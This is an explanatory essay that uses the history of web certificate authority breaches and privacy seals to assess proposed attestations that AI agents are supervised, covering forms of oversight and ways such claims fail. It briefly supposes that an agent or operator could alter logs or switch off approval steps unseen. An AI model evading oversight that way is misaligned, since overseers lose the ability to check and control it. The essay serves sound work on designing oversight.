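# What the failures of web certificate authorities teach about attesting that AI agents are supervised

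## What a web certificate asserts and what an oversight attestation would assert

A web certificate is a small signed file that lets a browser establish which website it has reached. Organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) issue these files, and the makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to accept. Since 2025, researchers, standards groups and companies have proposed similar signed statements about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions such as sending email or buying goods. In some of these proposals, an issuer would certify that an agent is supervised, meaning that a person, or a system outside the agent, watches, approves or can stop what it does. Such a statement is an oversight attestation. CAs have signed statements for strangers to rely on since the mid-1990s, and several have failed publicly, so their history can help in judging oversight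 attestations.

Suppose an agent asks a company that stores legal files for one of them, on behalf of a firm the company has never dealt with. The request carries the signed statement "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this wording as an example of what organisations claim about their agents. The storage company's software finds the signature valid, so the company knows that the holder of a certain key signed those words and that nobody has altered them since. If it can connect the key to a name it recognises, it also knows whose words they are, but it still doesn't know whether anyone approves the emails.

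The statement's value therefore depends on who issued it, what exactly the issuer certified, and how such a statement can turn out to be false (and who would then notice). The same questions apply to web certificates, and answering them starts with what a browser does when it receives one.

### How a browser checks a certificate

The owner of a website first generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce the owner's signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. But a public key doesn't show who owns it, so a visitor cannot tell a bank's key from a thief's. The CA therefore signs a file, the certificate, that ties the public key to a domain name. The party that obtains the certificate and presents it is the subscriber. The party that decides whether to accept the certificate,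 here the browser and its user, is the relying party.

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for certificates, specifies how software should test a certificate's signature, dates, issuer and revocation status. Browsers also check that the name in the certificate matches the site's and that the server holds the matching private key. The whole check runs in outline as follows.

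1. The server sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The browser verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate, which rules out a server that has merely copied somebody else's certificate.
2. The browser compares the domain name in the certificate with the name in the address that the user requested.
3. The browser verifies the CA's signature on the certificate. For that it needs the CA's public key.
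4. Usually the browser does not hold that key in advance. It finds the key in a further certificate, which a higher CA has signed for the lower one, and follows the chain until it arrives at a root, a CA whose public key came with the browser or the operating system.
5. For every certificate below the root, the browser confirms that the current date falls within the validity period. The standard also requires a check that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, that is, withdrawn it before expiry.

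The chain has to end at a root, and nobody has signed for the root in a way that the browser can verify. Cooper and colleagues call the choice of a root "a matter of policy". In practice, browser and operating system makers set that policy through root programs, which are lists of trusted CAs with rules for joining and staying on them. Many of the rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software makers. Its rulebook, the *Latest Baseline Requirements*, binds a CA only once software makers adopt and enforce it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, does so through its own root policy. A CA's authority on the web therefore comes from a few software companies, which can remove it from their lists.

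The storage company likewise needs a reason to accept this issuer's key, and it must have settled on that reason before the request arrives. The other checks carry over easily. In *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agents' credentials, a service that receives a request from an agent verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the credential, and checks whether the requested action falls within what a person has permitted. Software can do all of this quickly and without judgement.

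### What the CA checks before it signs

For the basic kind of certificate, the CA establishes only that the requester controls the domain name, using an automated check called domain validation. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the procedure at a non-profit CA that issues free certificates. Software on the applicant's server requests a challenge from the CA, such as placing a file at a specified path on the site. The software places the file and notifies the CA, which then looks for it from several points on the network. The site has no certificate yet, so the check can't run over a secure connection, and an attacker who controlled one route could fake the answer if the CA looked from only one point.

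An applicant can also put a value given by the CA into the domain's DNS record, the public directory entry for the name. If the value is random, the Forum's rules require at least 112 bits of entropy, which makes it impractical to guess. Once the check succeeds, the CA signs the certificate. Certificates issued since 15 March 2026 may last no more than 200 days.

Control of a domain is easy to certify because the CA can check it from outside, the test has a yes-or-no answer, and the CA does not have to take the applicant's word for anything.

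In *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, Aas (2015), then head of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, explained that a domain-validated certificate ties a key to a domain and carries no information about the site's content, its reputation or who runs it. A dishonest site can therefore hold a correct certificate. In the first three months of 2017, Netcraft, an internet security company, blocked phishing attacks on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates, and the CAs could have followed every rule in issuing those certificates.

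Many users thought otherwise. In Google's 2021 research, reported in Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*, only 11% of participants correctly understood the lock symbol that browsers showed beside a secure address. Google decided to replace the symbol with one that did not suggest trustworthiness. Readers may similarly take a label such as "supervised agent" to mean that the agent is safe or its operator is honest.

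Aas gave practical reasons why CAs should not try to certify more. A CA has no ongoing view of a site's content, which can change much faster than the CA can issue and withdraw certificates. A dishonest applicant whom one CA refuses can also go to a laxer one. Let's Encrypt checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, as a concession to people who expected it, but stopped in January 2019. The difficulties Aas described all apply to supervision, probably more strongly. An operator can switch off an approval step an hour after the issuer has checked it, and outsiders may see no change.

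### Authentic and true

A valid signature proves that a particular key holder made the statement and that the text is intact. Whether the statement is true depends on what the signer did before signing. Cooper and colleagues warn that the procedures a CA follows "greatly affect the assurance" a reader should place in its certificates. The general standard even allows a CA to sign a certificate based on the subject's own assertion. The Forum's stricter rules forbid this for domain names, but a browser's signature check would give the same result either way.

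The signature also verifies when a thief steals the CA's private key and signs with it. Signing a certificate that is false or breaks the issuing rules is called misissuance, and the relying party's check cannot detect it. Cryptography does not secure any of the assumptions that *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* (Zeltser, 2026) lists behind the original design: CAs would not issue fraudulently, browsers would honour revocations, and the list of roots would stay stable.

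A claim about supervision has a further weakness, which is vagueness. A domain name is an exact string of characters. "A person approves every external email" could refer to this month or last year, to every message or only those with attachments, to one approval per email or one for a batch. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things:

- the policy, and which version of it;
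- the actions and the period covered;
- the records that would settle the matter, and who writes them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The statement in the example specifies none of these beyond "every external email". An issuer could sign it in good faith, and the storage company still wouldn't know exactly what the issuer had attested to. According to Zhao and colleagues, even complete records wouldn't show what the approver understood.

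### Agents, instances and operators

The word "agent" is also vague. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments. It distinguishes these from an agent instance, which is the underlying model as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Instances of the same agent can behave differently. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent.

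The distinction matters because supervision depends on how an operator runs particular instances. Suppose two firms buy the same product, but only one has a clerk check outgoing mail before it is sent. A developer's certificate for the product would cover both firms and wrongly describe the second as supervised. The attestation has to identify the instances it covers, and the storage company has to be able to confirm that it is dealing with one of them. Chan and colleagues, who compare certificates for agents with those for websites, list this confirmation among the open research questions.

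They also suggest that a certificate might state how much autonomy an operator has authorised an agent to exercise. They add that agents under more regular human oversight are not necessarily more trustworthy, and that a certificate should contain only what someone can feasibly know about the agent. Otherwise it creates a false sense of security.

### What "supervised" can mean

Several quite different arrangements go by the name of oversight, and a true statement about one of them can leave a great deal open.

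| Form of supervision | What the person or outside system does | What may be true all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Permits or refuses an action, or a batch of them, before the agent carries it out | The approver accepts hundreds of requests without reading them |
| Monitoring during the action | Follows what the agent does and flags anything suspicious | Nobody has the authority to act on a flag |
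| Power to stop | Can block an action or halt the agent | Nobody is watching, so nobody uses the power |
| Review afterwards | Examines records of what the agent did | The damaging email left days earlier |
| Named responsible person | Answers to others for the agent's actions | That person has never looked at the agent's work |

Operators can combine these forms. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer" made of a monitoring system, which detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and an interface for intervening. A trusted automated system could intervene in place of a person, especially where the layer flags many actions. An attestation that mentioned only "oversight" would be equally true of an agent supervised by attentive staff and one supervised by another program.

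Approval varies just as much in strength. In Ganesan's design, the approver's own device displays a summary of one action and signs a fingerprint of that action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window is weaker evidence, because the agent's own software may record it. Naming a responsible person is a different kind of claim. It is valuable because it gives an injured party somebody to hold accountable after the event, but it does not imply that anyone supervised the agent.

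European law will soon require more than the label. Zhao and colleagues report that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Article 12 requires that the systems allow automatic logging, but it does not specify which records would show whether a given claim about an agent is true. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I.

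### Three meanings of attestation

The word "attestation" causes trouble of its own, because engineers and accountants use it for different things.

An attestation, in the sense closest to a web certificate, is an issuer's signed claim about someone else. In *AgentDID* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, an issuer verifies that an agent complies with, for example, data protection rules and signs the result into a credential. This design assumes there is an issuer qualified to verify compliance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation more strictly, as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word for it. A signature alone does not meet this definition, because a counterparty without evidence to examine still has to trust the issuer.

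Hardware engineers use "attestation" more narrowly. In remote attestation, a protected component in a distant machine computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the machine's owner cannot extract. A verifier compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, says the strength of this evidence depends on how well the hardware protects the key and on whether the verifier understands what the signature covers. It also distinguishes evidence about running code from evidence about where a key came from, and neither can substitute for the other. For the email claim, remote attestation could show that a mail program with an approval step was running, but not that a person pressed the button or that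 no email left through another program.

In accounting, an attestation is a professional's report on someone else's statement. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for such work, the practitioner checks before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria for judging the statement and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. An auditor can interview staff and inspect procedures, which a chip cannot do. But the report usually comes out after the period it covers, and it offers an opinion rather than the yes-or-no result of a signature check.

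The web already combines the accountant's kind of attestation with the issuer's. A CA signs certificates one at a time, by machine, and an outside auditor periodically gives an opinion on whether the CA's processes and controls comply with the Forum's rules. The auditor's report goes to the browser's maker, not the browser, and the maker reads it when deciding whether the CA may stay on the list.

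## 1995 to 2025: authorities that were breached or broke the rules

Netscape brought encrypted connections to the web in 1995, with a list of trusted CAs built into its browser. Two outside checks on those CAs developed over the following years. An auditor could withhold a favourable opinion, and a browser maker could remove a CA from its list. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, browser makers first removed a root CA entirely in 2011, after an intruder had used it to spy on internet users in Iran. Since then they have removed or phased out CAs large and small, usually because someone other than the CA or its auditor found the fault.

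### One list, any name

Once a CA has passed its audit and joined a root program, it can sign certificates for almost any domain name. A browser will normally accept a certificate for a Californian search engine from a small Dutch CA as readily as one from the CA the search engine uses. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, compared four root programs in early 2019 and found that Microsoft, however, confined government CAs to .gov domains and their own country's domains, while Apple, Google and Mozilla had no such rule.

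The owner of a website therefore gains little protection by choosing a careful CA. An attacker who wants a false certificate for the site can try every CA on the list and needs only one to give way. Suppose there are n CAs, each with a probability p of suffering a compromise in a given year, and suppose the failures are independent. One CA gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is

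1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is, for illustration, 0.5% a year, the chance that at least one of ten CAs is compromised in a given year is about 5%. The chance is about 25% with 57 CAs, the number taking part in Mozilla's program in February 2019, and about 39% with 100. Over five years, the chance with 100 CAs rises to 92%. Halving either the number of CAs or the risk at each lowers the 39% to about 22%, so a root program can protect users by raising its standards or by shortening its list.

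Real failures are not independent, because CAs share software and one intruder can attack several of them. A year without any compromise is therefore more likely than the formula gives, but a year with a compromise tends to involve more CAs.

As a partial remedy, domain owners can publish a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain, and since 2017 every CA has had to check for it. This prevents honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls a CA's signing system can skip the check.

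The way CAs earn their money adds to the risk. Websites pay for certificates, but a false one mostly harms visitors, who never chose the CA. Serrano and colleagues suggest this may create moral hazard, because the CA decides how much risk to take but does not bear the harm. An issuer that charged agent operators for oversight attestations would be in the same position. If relying parties accepted any approved issuer's statement about any agent, the risk of a false attestation would also grow with the number of issuers, as it does with CAs.

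### Comodo and DigiNotar, 2011

Comodo, one of the larger CAs, sold certificates through resellers and let some of them check applicants for certificates that Comodo then signed, an arrangement known as delegated checking. In March 2011 an intruder took over a reseller's account and ordered certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and other well-known sites, and Comodo's systems signed them. Comodo revoked the certificates, browser makers blocked them, and Comodo stayed on the lists. The intruder exploited a weak partner whose checks Comodo accepted, and so didn't need to steal Comodo's signing key. The n in the formula should therefore count such partners as well as CAs.

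The hacker who claimed responsibility for the attack said he still had access to Comodo resellers and to most CAs, according to SecurityWeek. He may have been boasting, but investigators found the Comodo intruder's signature in a script on a server at another CA, DigiNotar.

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach at DigiNotar, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs it from about 400 disk images.

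| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder breaks into DigiNotar's outer web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The first false certificate |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and revokes those it knows of |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google support forum |
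| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the false Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws trust, as do most browser makers that have not already done so |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar's CA servers stood in a physically secured room, on a part of the network not directly reachable from the internet. The intruder tunnelled in through other compromised machines, past a firewall whose rules had many exceptions, and took over all eight CA servers. The signing keys were in a separate hardware module, and staff had to insert a smartcard to activate them. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when anyone had used the cards. But some of the servers had been signing routine revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key, so an intruder on those servers could get the module to sign certificates without ever holding a key.

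Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still hint at what had happened, but their absence didn't show that nothing had. Some serial numbers on the servers matched no certificate in DigiNotar's records. Since nobody could reliably separate the CA's genuine certificates from the intruder's, blocking the known false ones was not enough, and DigiNotar had to be removed from the lists of trusted CAs. Logs meant to prove that an AI agent is supervised have the same weakness if the agent or its operator can alter them.

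DigiNotar discovered the false certificates when a broken routine test was restored and showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. The company hired a security firm and by the end of July believed it had contained the incident. It had made no public announcement and had missed the false certificate covering all of Google's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept traffic to Google, probably by feeding false entries into the directories that translate domain names into network addresses.

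The forum post came 40 days after DigiNotar's own discovery. Chrome showed the warning only because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, so a false certificate for an ordinary bank would have passed unnoticed. The Dutch government's computer emergency team learned of the incident from its German counterpart.

A browser can check with the CA whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server logged these queries. Queries about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 different internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never make the check. Evidence of the attack was therefore accumulating on DigiNotar's own server while its staff thought the incident was over.

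DigiNotar had passed the audits required by the browsers' lists and its Dutch accreditation. It collapsed 23 days after the forum post, but moving its customers off its certificates took longer. The certificates for government services were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration, taking extra precautions, kept using some of its own after most of the others had gone in November.

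### From blocking certificates to removing CAs

Once the full extent of the breach was known, there was little reason to keep trusting DigiNotar. Withdrawing trust from an authority that was still a working business was harder, because its customers' sites would stop loading, and browser makers only gradually became willing to do it.

| CA and year | Fault | Who found it | What browser makers did, and how fast |
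|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | An intruder used a reseller's account | Comodo | Blocked the false certificates and kept the CA |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder controlled all its CA servers | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user | Removed it within about a week of the public warning |
| TürkTrust, 2013 | It mistakenly gave customers certificates that could sign for any site | Google, through Chrome | Blocked those certificates and kept the CA |
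| CNNIC, 2015 | It gave a customer the power to sign, and the customer intercepted traffic | Google | Google announced the removal within weeks |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Backdated certificates and an undisclosed takeover | Outside researchers and Mozilla | Refused new certificates within months, then removed the roots |
| Symantec, 2017 | Test certificates for other people's domains, and poor checks by partners | Google and outside researchers | Phased it out by 2018 |
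| Entrust, 2024 | Years of broken rules and unmet commitments | Browser makers and outside reviewers | Chrome refused new certificates after about four months |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | A year of poor compliance | Google | Chrome refused new certificates after 62 days |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | It mixed web certificates with other uses under one root | Google | Chrome set a cut-off 82 days ahead |
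| eMudhra, 2026 | Signing keys that anyone could guess | An outside researcher | Firefox blocked the certificates in under three hours |

TürkTrust, a Turkish CA, and CNNIC, the Chinese internet registry, had both given outsiders the power to sign certificates. TürkTrust had done so by mistake, and one recipient used that power to produce a false certificate for Google. Chrome's extra check for Google's own sites caught it, as it had with DigiNotar. CNNIC had signed a certificate for an Egyptian company, which installed it in a device that intercepted traffic on the company's network. CNNIC had not been breached, but it had trusted the wrong customer, and Google now considered that reason enough to remove it.

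WoSign, a Chinese CA, bought the Israeli CA StartCom without informing the root programs. It also backdated certificates to evade a ban on SHA-1, a method of fingerprinting data that was no longer safe. Serrano and colleagues class such backdating among the breaches that CAs committed knowingly. Mozilla and Apple stopped trusting both companies in 2016.

Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs and owner of the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands, was a much bigger problem. Over several years it had issued test certificates for domains it did not control. It had also let partner companies check applicants without proper supervision, the same weakness that was behind the Comodo attack. If browsers had dropped Symantec overnight, a great many legitimate sites would have shown warnings, and users might have learned to click through them. Google and Mozilla instead announced a phased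 withdrawal in 2017, which Chrome completed in 2018. Symantec sold the business to another CA, DigiCert. The CA/Browser Forum's rules now require a CA to do the domain check itself.

In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established North American CA. Google's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* cites "a consistent pattern of unmet commitments". By then Google had a gentler way to withdraw trust. Chrome accepts a certificate if a public log recorded it before a set date and rejects it if it was logged later. Sites keep working until their existing certificates expire, which gives their owners time to find another CA. The log's operator supplies the date, so a CA can't avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates, as WoSign had done.

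Google used the same method to end Chrome's trust in Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, announcing the decision on 30 May 2025. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* gives 31 July as the last day on which the two could issue new certificates that Chrome would accept. The blog post *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treated the news as familiar. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* requires a CA to bring Chrome's users more value than risk and to produce evidence of improvement after an incident, so Google did not have to show that anyone had been harmed.

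The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional lost its place on Chrome's root list because of how its root was structured. Since 15 June 2026 Chrome has required that a root on its list be used only for website certificates. Firmaprofesional's root also supported seven CA certificates for timestamps, email and other purposes. clopez (2026), writing for the company in *Firmaprofesional*, reported that none of the seven had ever issued a website certificate. But Firmaprofesional had twice confirmed that it intended to comply with Chrome's policy, had not answered three messages from Google about it, and had no plan for meeting the deadline. It accepted the phase-out and moved its customers' website certificates to DigiCert.

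### eMudhra, October 2026

The most serious fault of 2026 was in the keys of eMudhra, an Indian CA. A public key is calculated from a private key. The calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse if the private key is properly random. For the kind of key eMudhra used, the private key should be a random 384-bit number. Drawing on the work of the researcher Scott Helme, Greig (2026) reported in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that one of eMudhra's private keys was the number four, and others were 56 and 115. An attacker can find a number that small by running the calculation on 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate, and can then sign certificates for any website.

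Eight of eMudhra's CA certificates had weak keys. A researcher called Wayne proved it by signing a short message with each private key, and reported it on 17 October 2026. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* reports that the news reached Mozilla at 20:06 UTC and that Firefox was blocking the certificates by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft three days later. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery and announced on 22 October that it was leaving the business, which brought in 1% of its revenue. Mozilla had already removed the root above the eight certificates from its list, and eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026) reported on 27 October that Google was also removing an eMudhra root.

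The keys dated from April 2025, so for 18 months anyone could have worked them out from the certificates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports no entries for the eight CAs in the public logs during that time, so browsers that require a log entry would have refused any forgery. Much other software doesn't require one, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it. Sectigo (formerly Comodo) had also signed for the weak CAs, so software that trusted Sectigo's root could have accepted forgeries even if it had never listed eMudhra as trusted.

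### What the auditors had missed

Two independent audits failed to catch the fault in the eMudhra keys. The company traced it to one step in its key ceremony, the scripted procedure in which staff generate a CA's keys before witnesses. This partly explains why the auditors missed it, since checking that staff followed the script does not reveal an error in the script itself. A program that tried small numbers against the public keys would have found the fault almost at once.

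CA audits have more general limits. Accountants usually do them, and few accountants are security specialists. They examine a sample of transactions from evidence the CA supplies, and the CA pays them. The CA's systems may change many times between annual audits. Every CA in the table was on lists that require favourable audits, yet each was breached or broke the rules.

Audit reports have also been faulty. Serrano and colleagues found 25 incidents in which a report was wrong, misleading, late or missing, and in 24 of them someone other than the CA pointed out the problem. No cause appears in the public record for 13 of the 25. An auditor was the main offender in seven of the incidents they studied, and some root programs have barred auditors from certifying CAs.

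The audits still have value. A weakness that an auditor finds and the CA repairs seldom becomes a public incident, so a list of failures understates what audits achieve. The reports also give browser makers grounds for asking questions, and Microsoft can demand an extra audit going back to a date it chooses. But the record shows that a favourable audit is not good evidence that a CA's systems are secure when a browser relies on them. An annual audit of an AI agent's supervision would probably be even weaker evidence, because supervision is so easy to switch off.

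### A count of 379 incidents

The famous cases are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Serrano and colleagues reviewed more than 1,300 reports, most of them from Mozilla's public tracker, and excluded those that did not concern a CA's conduct or where fault was still disputed. That left 379 incidents, one from 2001 and the rest from 2008 to early 2019.

The largest group, 146 incidents or 39%, involved certificates with fields that did not follow the rules. Another 39 incidents involved faulty revocation services. The kinds of incident that make headlines were much rarer. A CA had issued rogue certificates in 12 cases and might have done so in another 18, and somebody had hacked a CA or one of its partners in 11.

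| Main causes | Incidents | Reported by the CA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 91 | 24 |
| The CA misread the rule or did not know of it | 69 | 8 |
| The CA's business decisions, or testing | 52 | 5 |
| An individual's mistake | 37 | 9 |
| A faulty internal procedure | 29 | 6 |
| Poor checks on the applicant | 24 | 4 |
| Weak security | 15 | 2 |

The 52 incidents in the third row, 14% of the total, are the most troubling because, according to Serrano and colleagues, the CAs knew the requirements but put their business first. Some charged customers for revoking compromised certificates, and some sold certificates to people who wanted to intercept traffic. Poor checks on applicants also mattered out of proportion to their number, because they led to seven of the 12 rogue-certificate incidents, while weak security led to only two.

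CAs themselves reported 67 of the 379 incidents, or 18%. None of the 12 rogue-certificate incidents came to light through the CA responsible. Of the 77 root CAs and auditors in the sample, 59 had never reported an incident. Serrano and colleagues found many cases in which the CA knew of the problem and kept quiet, though CAs cannot report problems they have not noticed.

These figures count only recorded incidents, so they depend on how closely people looked. Reports rose steeply in the later years, after public logs and free checking tools had made faulty certificate fields easy to spot. The counts also don't measure how dangerous a CA is. DigiCert's roots had the most incidents, 60, but many of those came from other companies whose certificates chained to those roots. Let's Encrypt had seven incidents and over 92 million current certificates, compared with DigiCert's 12.6 million certificates.

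The types of error have also changed since 2019. Mozilla's representative described a shift from manual errors to faults in how automated systems are designed and configured, according to minutes that the CA/Browser Forum (2026) published in March.

The most relevant finding for oversight attestations may be that many of these faults were visible in the certificate itself. Anyone with a checking program can find a badly formed field or a key that is too short, but a false claim of supervision leaves no such trace in the file.

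### The power of the browser makers

Some people object that browser makers hold too much power over CAs. Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla all reserve the right to remove a root at their own discretion, and Google claims a similar right for Chrome. Serrano and colleagues found that only Mozilla used a public process to decide on new members, and even Mozilla kept the final decision for itself. They also identified incidents to which the concentration of power among root programs had arguably contributed, and they warned of conflicts of interest. Google is the plainest example, since it makes the dominant browser and runs its own CA.

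Google's power has grown since their study. In 2019 Chrome mostly relied on the operating system's list of roots. Google now keeps its own list, and its rules cover far more than misconduct. DigiCert has told customers that Chrome will allow each CA at most two active roots for website certificates from 15 September 2027. As Firmaprofesional's case shows, a smaller CA that gives up under such rules may pass its customers to a larger one, so the list gets shorter while the largest CAs grow. By the weakest-link formula, a shorter list reduces the chance that some CA fails in a given year, but larger CAs are harder to remove if they break the rules as Symantec did.

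Not every removal is a penalty, however. In Wilson's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, Mozilla announced that it was retiring a batch of old roots and advised their users where to move.

The best argument for leaving browser makers with the power to remove certificate authorities is their record of using it. They removed CNNIC, WoSign and Symantec when favourable audits had not stopped the misconduct. The eMudhra case also shows why governments might do the job less well. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT opened an investigation but defended the company and complained of "fear mongering" on social media while anyone could forge certificates with the company's keys. The ministry had a stake in the outcome, since eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs that major browsers trusted at root level. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links to complaints that two Indian government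 sites had stopped loading in Firefox.

The removals in the table all followed documented faults. If anything, the record suggests that browser makers have been slow to act. Serrano and colleagues point to repeat offenders that were not removed, and Symantec's customers had far longer to move than Chunghwa Telecom's. A CA that believes a browser maker has treated it unfairly still has no independent body to appeal to. Public case files only partly make up for this defect, because they let outsiders judge the decision but not reverse it.

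The power also extends only to the browser makers' own software. Brian Fox, co-founder of the security firm Sonatype, told Greig that dozens of other products carry their own lists of trusted CAs, and that most organisations keep no inventory of them. The eight eMudhra certificates were not due to expire until April 2040, and an outdated program that never checks for revocation may keep trusting them until somebody updates it.

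## 2006 to 2019: seals and certificates that vouched for more than a name

An ordinary web certificate confirms only that whoever requested it controlled the domain name. A shopper entering a card number would also like to know who runs the site and whether they will misuse the details. Privacy seals, sold since the late 1990s, vouched for how a site treated personal information. Extended validation certificates, which CAs introduced about a decade later, vouched for the legal identity of the site's owner. Both come closer to an oversight attestation than an ordinary certificate does, because the issuer has to investigate an organisation, and the organisation can change afterwards.

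### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe, founded in California in 1997, let websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, display its seal if they met its privacy rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) described a scheme that seldom looked for violations. Members paid up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed themselves. TRUSTe reported only two revocations in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated and cleared the company Gratis Internet. Litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

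A seal that is easy to get appeals most to sites that have trouble looking honest without one. Economists call this adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer differ from everyone else in a way that others cannot see, as when bad drivers buy more car insurance than good ones.

An invented example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 websites, or 2%, are dishonest. The seal's issuer accepts everyone who pays, and 60% of the dishonest sites and 20% of the honest ones buy the seal. It then appears on 120 dishonest sites and 1,960 honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sealed site is dishonest is

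(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.012 / 0.208 ≈ 5.8%

Of the 7,920 sites without a seal, 80 (1.0%) are dishonest. A visitor who sees the seal should therefore be more suspicious than before.

Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of honesty only if honest sites are more likely to hold it than dishonest ones. Here, 20% of honest sites hold it, against 60% of dishonest ones. Stricter checking lowers the 60%. If the issuer still accepts every honest applicant, the calculation changes as follows.

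| Share of dishonest applicants rejected | Chance that a sealed site is dishonest | Chance that an unsealed site is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| Two in three | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Nine in ten | 0.6% | 2.3% |

In this example, an issuer that catches half of the dishonest applicants still sells a seal that is worse than useless. Honest applicants also have to spend time and money on strict checks. If half of them gave up, the issuer would have to reject five in six dishonest applicants just to keep the seal from being worse than useless.

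Edelman tested whether TRUSTe's seal marked more or less trustworthy sites by comparing its members with the rest of about half a million of the most visited websites. The trustworthiness data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses.) By this measure, 50 of 924 TRUSTe members were untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 13,148 of 528,457 other sites, or 2.5%. TRUSTe's members still did worse after Edelman allowed for traffic and type of site, and when the comparison covered only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

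TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that some of the worst members Edelman had named were no longer in the program. Its objection to SiteAdvisor has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a member could obey them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. Edelman answered that users took the seal as a sign of good business practices generally. The study is therefore good evidence that the seal misled people who read it that way, but it doesn't measure how many members broke TRUSTe's rules.

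A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better in the sample, with only three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members, though the difference is statistically uncertain because the numbers are so small. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and go through a detailed evaluation. The process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy seals when Edelman checked. It later closed the program to new applicants.

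In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman suggests that sites keep paying for a worthless seal because users are slow to learn that it is worthless. In his account, respectable early members give the seal a reputation that later ones exploit. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this pattern. None of its 28 members in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge past members by their recent behaviour. The issuer has little reason to stop the decline because, as Edelman points out, it earns a fee for every seal and nothing for turning an applicant away.

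### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

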